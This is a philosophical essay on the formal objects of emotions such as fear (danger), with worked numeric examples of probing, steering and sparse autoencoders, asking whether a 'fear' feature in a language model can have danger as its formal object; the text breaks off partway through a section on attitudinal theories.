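# Formal objects of emotion, and whether a learned feature in a neural network can have one

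## Emotions, their objects and features in neural networks

Emotions usually have objects. People fear something, resent someone, or regret something they did. Philosophers distinguish what an emotion is about from its formal object, a property that all emotions of that kind respond to. The formal object of fear is danger, and that of anger is something like a slight or an offence. The term comes from medieval philosophy, and Anthony Kenny brought it into modern discussion in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). Theorists have used it heavily since, but they disagree about what a formal object is and how an emotion comes to have one.

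The same question now arises for neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots. A network develops internal patterns of activity as it trains, and researchers name some of these patterns after emotions. The 2026 experiments on emotion vectors, for example, studied directions in a language model's activity that researchers extract from text about a named emotion. A pattern labeled "fear" presumably has something to do with fear, but it is much less clear whether danger is related to that pattern in the way it is related to a person's fear. Discussing this question requires some vocabulary from both fields.

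### A walker and a dog

A woman walking down a lane hears a bark behind the hedge. She turns, sees a dog with bared teeth come through a gap, and is afraid.

If someone is afraid of a dog, the dog is the particular object of her fear. Kenny called this the "material object", but Scarantino (2005), in *Explicating Emotions*, prefers the broader term "particular object", because a person can also be afraid that the world will end, which is not a material thing. A particular object can therefore be a thing, an event or a state of affairs. It need not be real, as when a child is afraid of a monster under the bed.

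The bark is a cause of her fear because it made her turn round, but a cause of fear need not be what the fear is about. Sager's review of *Action, Emotion and Will* describes a little girl who is terrified of the clown at her birthday party because she saw a horror film on late-night television. The clown is the object of her fear, although the film caused it. Drink can also cause an emotion without being its object. In an example from the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion*, a drunk man takes offence at an innocent remark. He is annoyed at an insulting quality that he has only imagined, which cannot have caused anything because the remark never had it.

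The bared teeth are the walker's grounds for fear, meaning what she notices about the dog that makes sense of her being afraid of it. If a friend asks why she was frightened, she will mention the teeth but is unlikely to mention a bad night's sleep, even if it made her jumpy. Grounds of this sort are ordinary facts, and a zoologist could record the state of the dog's teeth without any view on whether to run. The same thing can be both a cause and a ground. If the bark had sounded savage, for example, she might have cited it too.

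The formal object of her fear is the property of being dangerous. The dog must have this property for her fear to be correct, or fitting, as philosophers also put it, and its teeth are evidence that it does. If the dog turns out to be harmless, she was still really afraid of it, but her fear was mistaken.

It has proved hard to draw a general line between the cause of an emotion and its object. Kenny proposed a test for sentences of the form "A was angry because p". If A must know or believe that p for the sentence to be true, p belongs to the object of the anger, and if not, to its cause. A man can be gloomy because of his liver without knowing that he has liver trouble, so the liver is a cause. *Causes and Objects of Emotions* (Ellis, 1970) gives a counterexample. A wartime leader learns that his generals have bungled another battle, and hours later he flies into a rage at a nearby secretary.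 Someone consoles the secretary by saying that the generals' incompetence made him short-tempered. This explanation names a cause, since the rage was at the secretary. Yet it would be false if the leader did not believe his generals incompetent, so by Kenny's test it should name an object. Ellis concluded that ordinary talk about emotions is too loose for any watertight test, though in many cases people can tell cause from object perfectly well.

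The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the walker's case. A more important limitation here is that Kenny's test relies on what the subject believes, and for a single pattern of activity inside a network there may be no subject whose beliefs we could ask about. If the difference between what triggers a pattern and what the pattern is about applies to networks at all, it must depend on something other than a subject's beliefs.

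### Kenny's definition and where it came from

For any verb Φ that takes an object, such as "fear", "envy" or "clean", Kenny defined the formal object of Φ-ing as the object under the description "which must apply to it if it is to be possible to Φ it" (quoted by Scarantino). The plainest examples are physical actions. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, explains that only what is dirty can be cleaned and only what is wet can be dried. Someone who dried this carpet could have dried a different one instead, but the carpet had to be wet for them to dry it.

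Kenny thought that emotions have restrictions of this kind. A person cannot feel remorse for something they believe they had no part in, or envy something they believe is their own. The impossibility is conceptual, because whatever such a person felt would not count as remorse or envy. Scarantino gives the example of Trump Tower, which one person may be proud of, another envy, and a third fear. The building does not limit which of these emotions people can have toward it, but each emotion requires the person to see the building in a certain way.

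Kenny was arguing against Descartes and Hume, who in his view had treated emotions as inner impressions that merely happen to occur on certain occasions. If they were right, it would be a brute fact about human beings that nobody gets angry at being done a favour, or is afraid of what they already know to have happened. Kenny thought these limits follow from what anger and fear are, and that anyone who regarded them as discoveries about people had misunderstood those emotions.

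Scholastic philosophers in the medieval universities had already used the idea to sort the powers of the mind. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, held that passions differ in kind according to their objects: hope concerns a future good that is difficult but possible to obtain, and fear concerns a difficult future evil that one cannot resist. Earlier in the same work, under the heading *The Nature And Extent Of Sacred Doctrine*, he used sight as his example. A man, an ass and a stone have little in common, but all three are coloured, and colour is the formal object of sight.

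On Aquinas's account, nobody can see a thing that has no colour. Fear is different, because people are often afraid of harmless things, and this is a problem for Kenny's wording. If danger were a description that had to apply to a thing before anyone could fear it, nobody could fear a harmless dog. Kenny saw the difficulty and qualified his account of envy, whose formal object, he said, is something the envious person *believes* to be good. Massin accordingly takes Kenny's formal objects to be apparent values, so that only what seems dangerous can be an object of fear. *The objects of emotions* (1980), a chapter of a book on emotion, makes the same point by noting that one cannot seriously say "I'm afraid, but I don't think I'm in danger."

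There are two claims here, and they are easy to run together:

- A person can fear a thing only if it seems dangerous to that person.
- A person's fear of a thing is correct only if the thing is dangerous.

The first is close to Kenny. The second is what most later writers mean when they say that danger is the formal object of fear, and it is the sense to keep in mind. For networks it is also the more tractable of the two, because the first presupposes someone to whom things seem one way or another. The second asks only for a standard by which a state can be wrong. (Other uses of the notion, such as telling one kind of emotion from another, are a separate matter, and Teroni's *Emotions and formal objects* (2007) is a critical study of them.)

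### Belief, desire and the usual list

On this later reading, emotions are not the only attitudes with formal objects. Believing, desiring and fearing are all attitudes, or ways of relating to an object or a proposition, and each seems to bring its own standard. According to Müller, in *Minimal Rationality*, Ronald de Sousa, whose *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) did much to spread the idea, took the formal object of belief to be truth and that of desire to be goodness. A belief that the weather is nice, for example, is correct if it is true. In *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, Magalotti and Kriegel say that the particular object is the item to assess, and the formal object determines what to assess it for.

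Nearly everyone takes truth to be the formal object of belief, though some epistemologists prefer knowledge. The formal object of desire is more disputed. Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good*, defends the old scholastic formula that people desire only what they conceive to be good, and gives the good the same role in practical inquiry that truth has in theoretical inquiry. Mulligan (2008), in *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects*, instead pairs desire with "ought", so that someone correctly desires to do a thing if and only if he or she ought to do it. The two proposals differ over cases like learning the cello, which might be good, and which a person might rightly want to do, even if it isn't something he or she ought to do.

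For particular emotions there is a list that most writers draw on, with variations.

| Emotion | Usual formal object | A possible particular object |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | danger | a dog in the lane |
| Anger | a slight or offence | a colleague's remark |
| Shame | a failure to live up to one's ideal of oneself | a lie one told |
| Sadness | a loss | a friend's moving abroad |
| Disgust | the contaminating, or simply the disgusting | mould on the bread |
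| Surprise | the unexpected | snow in June |

The entries for fear, anger, shame and sadness follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), which takes them from the "core relational themes" of the psychologist Richard Lazarus. Lazarus used these themes to describe the sorts of evaluation that *cause* each emotion, and philosophers later borrowed them as formal objects. A claim about what usually causes anger thus became a claim about when anger is correct. The two claims are different, though they may well coincide for human emotions, and a good part of the argument about networks concerns whether one can infer the second from the first.

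Some formal objects on the list are also more informative than others. Saying that the formal object of disgust is the disgusting is nearly uninformative, and the same is true of several pairs in Mulligan's own table, such as admiration and the admirable or regret and the regrettable. Danger is more informative because one can explain what makes a thing dangerous, roughly that it is likely to do harm, without mentioning fear, and then check whether a given dog fits the description. This makes fear the best test case. Surprise is an odd case because to call snow in June unexpected is not to call it good or bad, and because whether it is unexpected depends on what somebody expected.

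Some states seem to have no particular object, as when someone is depressed or elated but not about anything. Kenny thought such cases were derivative and too uncommon to worry about. Others class them as moods, or suggest that a mood has the whole world as its object. Scarantino finds these responses ad hoc and prefers to start with the conditions under which a state succeeds or fails, then ask about its objects. That order suits neural networks, because it is far from obvious what the particular object of an internal pattern would be.

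### Activations, directions and a small example

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, applying a fixed function to it and passing the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each successive layer revises that vector based on the surrounding text.

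A network's activations are the numbers its units produce on a given input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers have often found that a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the text has the property. In this report, a feature is a learned pattern of this kind that researchers can measure and change.

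Suppose a layer has only two units, and a researcher runs many frightening and many calm sentences through it. The average activation is (2.2, 1.9) for the frightening sentences and (1.0, 0.3) for the calm ones. Subtracting the calm average from the frightening one gives (1.2, 1.6), a vector of length 2 that points from calm to frightening. Dividing it by its length gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1, which the researcher labels "fear".

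To read the feature from a new sentence, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of **u** and adds the results. Suppose "The dog bared its teeth at her" produces the activations (2, 1). Its reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If "The dog slept by the stove" produces (1, −0.5), its reading is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average reading is 2.84 for frightening sentences and 0.84 for calm ones, so the researcher might set a cut-off halfway, at 1.84, and classify every sentence above it as frightening. The result is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. In practice, researchers usually fit the direction and the cut-off to labelled examples with an optimisation procedure, but the finished probe does the same arithmetic.

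Millière and Buckner point out that probing is merely correlational, since a probe can decode information that is present in the activations but that the network doesn't use. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires intervening on the activations. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who studied grammatical number, which a model must track to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Erasing the information about number from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

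Steering interferes in a similar way, by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it. Adding three times **u**, which is (1.8, 2.4), to the sleeping dog's activations of (1, −0.5) gives (2.8, 1.9) and raises the fear reading from 0.2 to 3.2. The later layers then use the altered activations. If the model writes about growling and flight instead of the warmth of the stove, the direction has some influence on its output. But how the model behaves under a large artificial push is an imperfect guide to what the feature does at its usual strength, and a big enough push will produce nonsense.

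Probes and averages find only what the researcher already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding features without choosing them in advance. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that a researcher trains on the activations of the first network. It converts each activation vector **h** into a long list of non-negative strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and then tries to rebuild **h** as a sum of learned directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

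**h** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

The sum usually also includes a constant vector. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large totals of f, so only a few strengths differ from zero on any one input. The list usually has many more entries than the layer has units, because a network seems able to store more features than it has units, provided few are active together.

In the two-unit example, suppose the autoencoder has learned **d**₁ = (0.6, 0.8), which is the fear direction again, **d**₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and a number of others. The sentence about the bared teeth decomposes into 2.0**d**₁ + 1.0**d**₂, and the one about the stove into 0.2**d**₁ + 1.1**d**₂. The inputs on which **d**₂ is strong all mention dogs, so someone who looks through them labels it "dog". The two sentences have similar coefficients on the dog direction, but only the first has a large coefficient on the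 fear direction.

This tidy result leaves out nearly everything that interests a philosopher of emotion. The strengths for "dog" and "fear" are added together, but nothing in the sum makes the fear a fear *of* the dog. The label "fear" came from the sentences that the researcher sorted as frightening or, with the autoencoder, from the inputs on which the direction was strongest. Those inputs will include real and imaginary dangers, people trembling at harmless spiders, and very likely the bare word "afraid" in a dictionary entry. So far they are only causes of the feature's activation, as the bark was a cause of the walker's fright. Steering adds some knowledge of the feature's effects. Neither yet gives us a case like that of the friendly spaniel in the lane, where the state occurs and is mistaken. When the feature is strong on a sentence about a harmless dog, we can call that an error or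 count harmless dogs among the things the feature responds to, and its measured strength is the same under both descriptions. We therefore still need to explain what would make danger the formal object of a feature labelled "fear".

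## What a formal object does for an emotion

Philosophers use formal objects for several purposes, and a property could serve one without serving the others. Teroni's *Emotions and formal objects* examines the view that formal objects are values that distinguish kinds of emotion, make emotions intelligible and determine when they are correct. Teroni doubts the first claim and rejects a common version of the second, but still thinks formal objects have a fundamental role. All three claims need testing on cases, because a feature in a neural network might easily pass one test and be unable to pass another.

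### A property that depends on other properties

De Sousa's definition combines the three purposes. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, which de Sousa wrote, defines the formal object as a property that an emotion implicitly ascribes to its object and that lets us see the emotion as intelligible. In its example, again fear of a dog, the frightened person sees the dog's salivating maw and ferocious bark as frightening, and seeing the dog this way makes the emotion fear rather than some other emotion. If the dog blocking the path is a shih tzu, the fear is mistaken.

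De Sousa calls the maw and the bark "motivating aspects". Müller explains that a motivating aspect must not only cause the emotion but also be a reason that makes sense of it, as the bared teeth of the walker's dog were. *The Rationality of Emotion* describes the formal object, by contrast, as a second-order property, which a thing has only because of other things that are true of it. If two dogs are alike in their teeth, temper, training and the length of their chains, and the same person walks past each at the same distance, one cannot be dangerous and the other safe. Philosophers say that danger supervenes on the other facts. But dangerous things need not be alike in other ways. Thin ice, a gas leak and a savage dog have almost nothing in common except that each may hurt someone.

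We therefore can't identify the formal object of fear by collecting the ordinary features that frightening things share. Teeth are a reason for fear when a dog bares them in a lane, but not when a dentist's leaflet mentions them. A network feature that was active at every mention of teeth would be active for many passages about dangerous dogs, but it would not be responding to the danger.

### Telling emotions apart

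Philosophers turned to formal objects to tell emotions apart partly because feelings seemed unable to do it. William James had held that an emotion is a person's awareness of changes in the body, so that we are afraid because we tremble. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are the same. De Sousa's entry also recounts a 1962 experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with epinephrine, a stimulant, and put some of them in a room with an actor who behaved angrily and others with an actor who was silly and euphoric. The subjects' moods tended to follow the actor's. Many readers concluded that the arousal was the same in both rooms and that the person's view of the situation made it anger or euphoria. The evidence has since shifted, and de Sousa reports that a limited number of emotions do have distinct bodily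 profiles, though the 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the question as unsettled. But few people think that heart rate alone can distinguish guilt from embarrassment and shame.

On this proposal, two emotions differ in kind if and only if their formal objects differ. The proposal especially appeals to those who think emotions are perceptions of value. Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, notes that holding this view puts them under pressure to distinguish anger from fear by their formal objects.

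Different emotions can share a formal object. The formal object of sadness is usually said to be loss, and Taylor (2010), in *Affective Perception*, says the same of grief. Most people would say that the two emotions differ, since someone can be sad for an afternoon about a cancelled holiday without grieving for it. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, suggests dread, terror or despair as the fitting response to a future harm that is bound to happen, so three emotions could fit the same situation. Attitudes other than emotions can overlap in this way too, since guessing and believing are different but both are right when what one guesses or believes is true.

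A defender can always make the formal objects finer. For example, the formal object of grief might be the loss of a person, and that of sadness might be loss in general. This works for some pairs of emotions, and it is hard to prove that it must fail for the rest. But the easiest way to guarantee a different formal object for every emotion is to name each one after its emotion, so that the formal object of dread is the dreadful and that of terror is the terrifying. The formal objects then differ because the emotions do, so they would not help someone who could not already tell dread from terror.

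Teroni doubts that formal objects individuate emotions, and Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, agrees. Grzankowski thinks functional roles, meaning what usually causes a state and what it causes in turn, are more likely to individuate them. The psychologist Nico Frijda held a view of this sort, distinguishing emotions by the patterns of readiness for action that follow a person's appraisal of a situation. On such a view, dread and terror might differ because terror makes people run and dread keeps them awake, even if both concern a coming harm. Such roles have to allow for exceptions. Tietz (1973), discussing Kenny in *Emotional Objects and Criteria*, points out that a person petrified with fear may be too frightened to intend to escape.

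The case for functional roles seems strong, so a network could have distinct features for several emotions without any of them having a formal object. Researchers can tell two features apart by their directions, the inputs that activate them and the effects of steering with them. These measurements work even if there is nothing the features are supposed to respond to.

### Making an emotion intelligible

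Much of the support for Kenny's claim about what people can fear comes from how odd it sounds to say "I'm afraid, but I'm not in danger." The 2018 encyclopedia entry gives a more cautious version of the assumption, on which only what a person evaluates as dangerous can intelligibly be feared.

Philosophers call a fear recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgement. For example, a woman steps onto the glass floor of a viewing platform two hundred metres above a street. She has read how much weight the glass will bear, has just watched a school party jump on it, and is confident that it will hold, but her legs still shake. Hume described a similar case, in which a man hung from a high tower in an iron cage trembles although he knows that he cannot fall. In Taylor's more familiar example of a phobia, John believes that an ordinary house spider is harmless and judges that his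 fear of it is unwarranted, but still experiences the spider as frightening.

Tietz held that a person must believe danger is present in order to be afraid. Recalcitrant fear is a serious problem for that claim. Tietz says the belief need not be conscious, so perhaps John unconsciously believes that the spider will hurt him. But John would then have contradictory beliefs about the spider, and the only evidence for the unconscious one would be the fear it is meant to explain.

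A better defence of the link with danger relies on appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has just measured both. Similarly, the drop beneath the glass might look dangerous even to someone who knows that it is not. Sabine Döring and Peter Goldie have both compared emotions with perceptions in this respect, and Taylor reports the phrase "conflict without contradiction" for what the two have in common. The comparison fits the woman on the platform quite well. She grips the rail, tests the next pane with her toe, and would say, if asked, that she is thinking about falling. This is evidence that the drop looks dangerous to her, beyond the fact that she is afraid.

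It fits other cases less well. A man who fears buttons may have no idea what a button could do to him. If his fear is our only reason for saying that buttons appear dangerous to him, then "appears dangerous" means no more than "frightens him". The illusion also differs from fear in that nobody thinks it irrational to see the lines as unequal, while most people, including John, think there is something irrational about being afraid of a house spider.

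The button case does not refute the cautious version of the claim, which allows the man to be afraid of buttons and says only that his fear won't make sense to us. His fear largely doesn't make sense to us. It would make more sense if we learned that he had choked on a button as a small child, but although that would explain how he came to be afraid, we still wouldn't see what there is about a button to fear. Teroni distinguishes several ways in which emotions can be intelligible, and argues that philosophers are wrong to think that an emotion makes sense only when it rests on prior information about value. When the walker in the lane sees the dog's teeth and is afraid, her fear makes perfect sense even if she hasn't already judged the dog dangerous. Philosophers still dispute whether the reasons for fear must themselves be evaluative, and Díaz and Tappolet argue in *Reasons for Fear* that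 they need not be.

Danger helps us understand people who are afraid, but this kind of understanding comes too easily with a neural network. A researcher who labels a feature "fear" after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly has already found a pattern that makes sense to her. She would probably have found some sense in a rather different set of inputs too.

### Correct, justified, useful, decent and proportionate

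The remaining claim is that an emotion is correct if and only if its object has the property that is the emotion's formal object. Philosophers have been less willing to give up this claim than the others. Even Grzankowski, who distinguishes emotions by their functional roles instead, defines the formal object as the property that the object must have for the attitude to be fitting.

This standard is easy to confuse with another one, which shows up most clearly in desire. If a man wants a big piece of cake and gets it, his desire is satisfied, whether or not the cake is good for him. Whether it was a good thing to want is a separate matter. De Sousa and Morton (2002), in *Emotional Truth*, a paper in two parts of which de Sousa wrote the first, draws the same distinction for emotions. Where the emotion is directed at a thing, such as a dog:

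- the emotion is satisfied if and only if the thing exists;
- the emotion is successful if and only if the thing fits the emotion's formal object.

Where the emotion is directed at a proposition, as in the fear that *p*, it is satisfied if *p* is true and successful if *p* is dangerous. Fear of spiders may be satisfied without being successful, since there are plenty of spiders and most of them are harmless. De Sousa thinks that fear of monsters can be successful without being satisfied. This is less convincing, because a monster that does not exist is not dangerous, and a child who is afraid of one under the bed seems to be wrong about the danger as well as the monster. The account of fearing that *p* also leaves out how likely the harm is, which an account of danger has to include. A plane crash is dangerous, so the formula makes the fear that one's plane will crash successful on every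 flight, however safe the airline.

Most writers now call success fittingness or correctness. It is similar to several other ways of assessing an emotion, such as whether the emotion is justified, or warranted. Suppose a neighbour whom the walker has every reason to trust tells her that the spaniel at the farm has bitten two people, when it has never bitten anyone. Her fear of the dog is justified but incorrect, because the dog is harmless. Blatter gives a parallel case of someone who has good reason to believe that they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted but incorrect, because they have not won.

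An emotion's usefulness is also separate from its correctness. The walker's fear of a savage dog may be correct and still only harm her, if it makes her run and the dog chases people who run. Fear of a harmless dog might hurry her home before a storm, but it would still be incorrect because the dog is not dangerous. Moral objections do not settle correctness either. It may be cruel to laugh at a joke that is funny. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the inference from "it would be wrong to feel this" to "this emotion does not fit" the "moralistic fallacy". De Sousa describes racist disgust as morally inappropriate but intelligible through its link to paradigm cases of disgust. It is still incorrect, because the people it is directed at are not contaminating.

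Proportion is harder to separate from correctness. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size, so fear of a wasp might have the right shape, because a wasp can sting, but be far too large if it makes everyone flee a restaurant. Blatter treats danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something that someone values. Taken literally, this account makes fear of a shih tzu correct, though out of all proportion, because even a shih tzu has some chance of biting. De Sousa's verdict that the fear is mistaken requires a level of risk below which a thing does not count as dangerous. It is not obvious where that threshold should go, or that it should be the same for a toddler as for a vet. De Sousa holds that the truth of an emotion, unlike that of a belief, can come in degrees, which would make proportion part of correctness. The issue is practical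 for features because a feature's strength is a number, and a feature can be too strong on an input as well as strong on the wrong input.

Not everyone accepts that correctness is a matter of getting the object right. Pál-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express a person's cares, concerns and commitments, and that whether an emotion is fitting depends on that person's whole evaluative outlook. Both sides can agree that a dog that is dangerous to a toddler may be no danger to its trainer, but Pál-Wallin also makes fittingness relative to what the person cares about. If this is right, it is much harder to hold that a learned feature in a network can have a formal object. A single feature has no commitments, so we would first have to find an agent to whom the feature belonged, and then find out what the agent cared about.

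### The dangerous and the fearsome

It is not yet clear which property something must have for fear of it to be correct. De Sousa has used different words for this property. It is being frightening in his encyclopedia entry and "the Dangerous" in *Emotional Truth*, while Taylor cites *The Rationality of Emotion* among the works that favor the fearsome. Díaz and Tappolet mention dangerous, threatening, harmful and fearsome, and mostly use "dangerous" for simplicity. The choice often makes no difference, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find out whether some unfamiliar state is ever incorrect.

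The claim that fear is correct when its object is fearsome seems to tell us nothing, especially if "fearsome" just means "such that fear of it would be correct". Blatter calls this sort of answer trivial and uninformative. In 1974, de Sousa wrote that someone who explains a desire by saying that its object is good gives an answer that is "vacuous, but perfectly appropriate". He later suggested that such an answer merely repeats that one has the desire. Müller replies that this cannot be right, because "Because it's good" answers the question "Why do you want it?" and "I want it" does not. The reply is fair, though an answer can be appropriate and still be of little use to someone who needs to check it.

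Danger avoids the difficulty, since an actuary could estimate it without mentioning fear. Tietz questioned whether such a neutral description captures fear. A dictionary defines danger as exposure to injury, loss or some other evil, and a person in danger can be calm if he does not believe that it could harm him. Tietz argued that if we add that he must take the circumstances to be threatening, the description is no longer emotionally neutral. This is a good objection to using danger to identify who is afraid, but it does not affect the claim about correctness, which concerns when fear would be correct, whether or not anyone feels it.

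A stronger argument for making the fearsome, rather than the dangerous, the formal object of fear is that some things frighten people without appearing dangerous. Taylor gives the examples of clowns and of monsters in horror films, and thinks that people fear them for being freakish, grotesque or "disturbing". On this view, danger is only the most common thing that makes something fearsome. Some dangerous things would also be odd to fear. Eating badly for thirty years is dangerous, for example, but few people would understand being afraid of a plate of chips.

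Someone who holds that danger is the formal object of fear can answer some of these objections. Perhaps the viewer fears for the characters, who are in danger in the story, and perhaps clowns provoke unease, a relative of fear with its own formal object. Or fear of clowns may simply be incorrect, which is less harsh than it sounds, because incorrect fears are common and people are seldom to blame for them. The chips are harder to explain. One could say that the formal object of fear is danger close at hand, but it's hard to be sure whether this improves our account of danger or only adds to it what we already know about fear.

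Blatter's own puzzle causes more trouble. An investor hears from her broker that the stock market has just crashed, but her phone dies before she can ask about her shares. She is afraid that she has lost everything, and her fear seems reasonable. But her money is already either lost or safe, so no objective chance of harm remains. If the probability in the definition of danger is an objective chance, her fear cannot be correct, and since she can work this out, it seems she cannot be justified in it either. If the probability is only her own degree of belief, nearly every fear that makes sense will be correct, because anyone who thinks something is risky is thereby right to fear it. Blatter concludes that we should keep danger as the formal object and revise the usual account of warrant, on which a fear is warranted when one has good reason to think it fitting.

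D'Arms and Jacobson instead start from the emotions. According to Olson's (2023) review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, their book holds that philosophers have neglected values such as the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome, and that we should explain these values through dispositions to feel amusement, disgust and fear. The concepts "fearsome" and "funny" contain a reference to an emotion, so on this view the circularity that looked like a defect is to be expected.

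An obvious worry is that the explanation gets things backwards, since people think a joke is funny because of what is in it. Teroni's *Emotions as Value Enablers*, a paper on analyses of this kind, compares the explanation that a joke is funny because of its timing and incongruity with the explanation that it is funny because it merits amusement. The first gives the features that make the joke funny. The second gives a condition that must hold before those features can make it funny. Similarly, a promise binds only if it wasn't extracted under duress, but the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep it. In the case of fear, a dog's teeth make it fearsome, but if fear did not exist, nothing would be fearsome, however sharp its teeth. The triviality is then harmless as long as someone can say which features of a thing merit fear.

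Taylor models the fearsome on colour. To be red is to be the kind of thing that looks red to normal people in standard conditions, and to be frightening is to be the kind of thing that frightens them. This leaves room for error, as when a white wall looks red at sunset. It also means that if enough normal people are afraid of house spiders, house spiders are fearsome and fear of them is not a mistake. D'Arms and Jacobson want a standard of what merits fear rather than of what produces it, so they need to exclude reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers me a fortune to be afraid of a teacup, I have a reason to fear it, but the teacup is no more fearsome than before. Defining the right reasons as those that bear on danger would bring back the property that the fearsome was meant to replace. Their better option is to treat fear as a natural emotion, whose character we can study before deciding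 what merits it, and to look at what fear moves people to do.

Defining fear's formal object as the fearsome, meaning whatever merits fear, may well work for human beings, since we know independently that they get frightened. It doesn't help with a feature labelled "fear", because whether the state is anything like fear is part of what we want to find out. If the standard is whatever merits this state, and we don't know what the state is, we have no way to check it. Danger is therefore the better test here, even if the fearsome turns out to be the better account of human fear. The choice of standard also affects whether the feature's activation on a particular input counts as correct. Suppose the feature is strongly active on a story in which a man screams at a harmless spider. That activation looks mistaken if the standard is danger, but correct if the standard is what ordinary people tend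 to be frightened by.

### What it would take for a feature to be wrong

A feature that did no more than differ from its neighbours, or make sense to the people who studied it, would still lack a formal object in the sense that matters for fear. Correctness is the strictest of the three tests because it requires that the state could occur and be wrong. *Emotional Truth* gives three conditions for this. The state must be subject to a norm, it must determine that norm, and whether it meets the norm must depend on something other than the state.

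The probe in the two-unit example classified every sentence with a reading above 1.84 as frightening. If "The old spaniel trotted up, wagging its tail" gets a reading of 2.1, the researcher will call this a false alarm, but the standard she is applying came from her own labels. Another researcher, looking for sentences in which an animal approaches somebody, could have used the same direction and cut-off and counted the spaniel sentence as a success. For the feature itself to be wrong about the spaniel, something about the network has to make danger the standard, regardless of what anyone hoped to use the direction for.

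If we say instead that the feature's standard is whatever activates it, harmless dogs included, the standard comes from the feature, but the feature always meets it. The same problem arose for Blatter's investor on the reading that made nearly all fears correct. De Sousa's second and third conditions are therefore in tension. The standard must be tied to the feature's actual behaviour closely enough that the observer doesn't choose it, but loosely enough that the feature can make mistakes.

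Danger also has to be danger to someone. The walker feared for her own safety, but a dog in a sentence cannot bite the network that processes it. If a feature in a language model has danger as its formal object, the danger is most likely to a person in the text or to the writer, and the feature would be wrong if it activated when that person was safe.

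## Whether an emotion represents its formal object

Most philosophers of emotion agree that the walker's fear was incorrect if the dog in the lane was only the harmless spaniel, but they disagree about what makes danger the standard for her fear. Perhaps the simplest answer is that her fear represented the dog as dangerous, and was wrong in the way that a false belief is wrong. If that is right, anyone who wants to know whether danger is the formal object of a network feature should look for a representation of danger. But some philosophers think that an emotion can have a formal object without representing it, in which case a feature could have danger as its formal object even if the search found no representation of danger.

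According to the perceptual theory, the walker's fear of the dog is an experience of it as dangerous. According to the attitudinal theory, her fear is a way of reacting to the dog that is correct only if the dog is dangerous, but the fear does not represent the danger. According to the reactive theory, she first takes the dog to be dangerous, by some means other than fear, and is afraid of it for that reason.

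### Fear as an experience of danger

Christine Tappolet defends the perceptual theory in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016). As Massin explains her view, the walker sees this dog as dangerous rather than perceiving danger in the abstract. The walker does not need the concept of danger to do this, so babies and animals can also be afraid. Tappolet accepts that the comparison with perception has a limit. If someone hears a dog growl, the dog growled, but people can experience a dog as dangerous when it is not. The theory depends on this difference because it explains incorrect fear as a kind of illusion.

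Milona, who also defends the theory, says one major reason for its popularity is that recalcitrant fear, like that of the woman on the glass floor, does not feel like a contradictory judgement. Milona distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the identity version, which nearly all the theory's defenders hold, an emotion is just a felt representation of value. On the parthood version, that representation is only part of the emotion. Fear, for example, might also include a tendency to avoid the thing feared.

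An immediate worry is that danger does not seem to be part of what the walker fears. She fears the dog, not the proposition that the dog is dangerous. Grzankowski shows that this is no objection by separating three claims, which for the walker come out as follows:

1. Fear (walker, the dog)
2. Represent (walker, ⟨the dog, dangerous⟩)
3. Fear (walker, ⟨the dog, dangerous⟩)

The third claim describes someone who fears *that* the dog is dangerous, such as a person who has agreed to look after it for a week but hasn't met it yet. Perceptual theorists don't attribute this fear to the walker. They offer the second claim as an analysis of the first, so danger is part of their account of what fearing is, while the thing she fears is the dog.

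Another objection is that we see colours with our eyes and hear sounds with our ears, but it is not clear what we would perceive danger with. Whiting (2012), in *Are Emotions Perceptual Experiences of Value?*, argued that nothing can supply the modality that the perceptual theory needs, and that we should therefore reject it. This objection works against the view that fear is literally a sense, but it is less effective against Milona's formulation, which requires only that the representation of value be felt and not be a belief. That claim is weaker than the word "perceptual" suggests, and it leaves more to explain about why we should say that a feeling represents danger at all.

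### Fear as a way of taking the dog

Attitudinal theorists draw an analogy with belief. The belief that the shop is open is correct only if it is true, but it is about the shop, and its content need not include truth. Small children have beliefs before they can think about truth. Grzankowski adds that if believing something always meant believing that it was true, then believing that it was true would mean believing that it was true that it was true, and so on without end. Truth is the standard for beliefs because of what believing is, and attitudinal theorists hold that danger is the standard for fear because of what fearing is.

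Grzankowski compares this with kicking a ball gently, where the gentleness belongs to the kicking and not to the ball. Similarly, the walker represents the dog in the danger way, which is supposed to differ from representing it as having the property of being dangerous.

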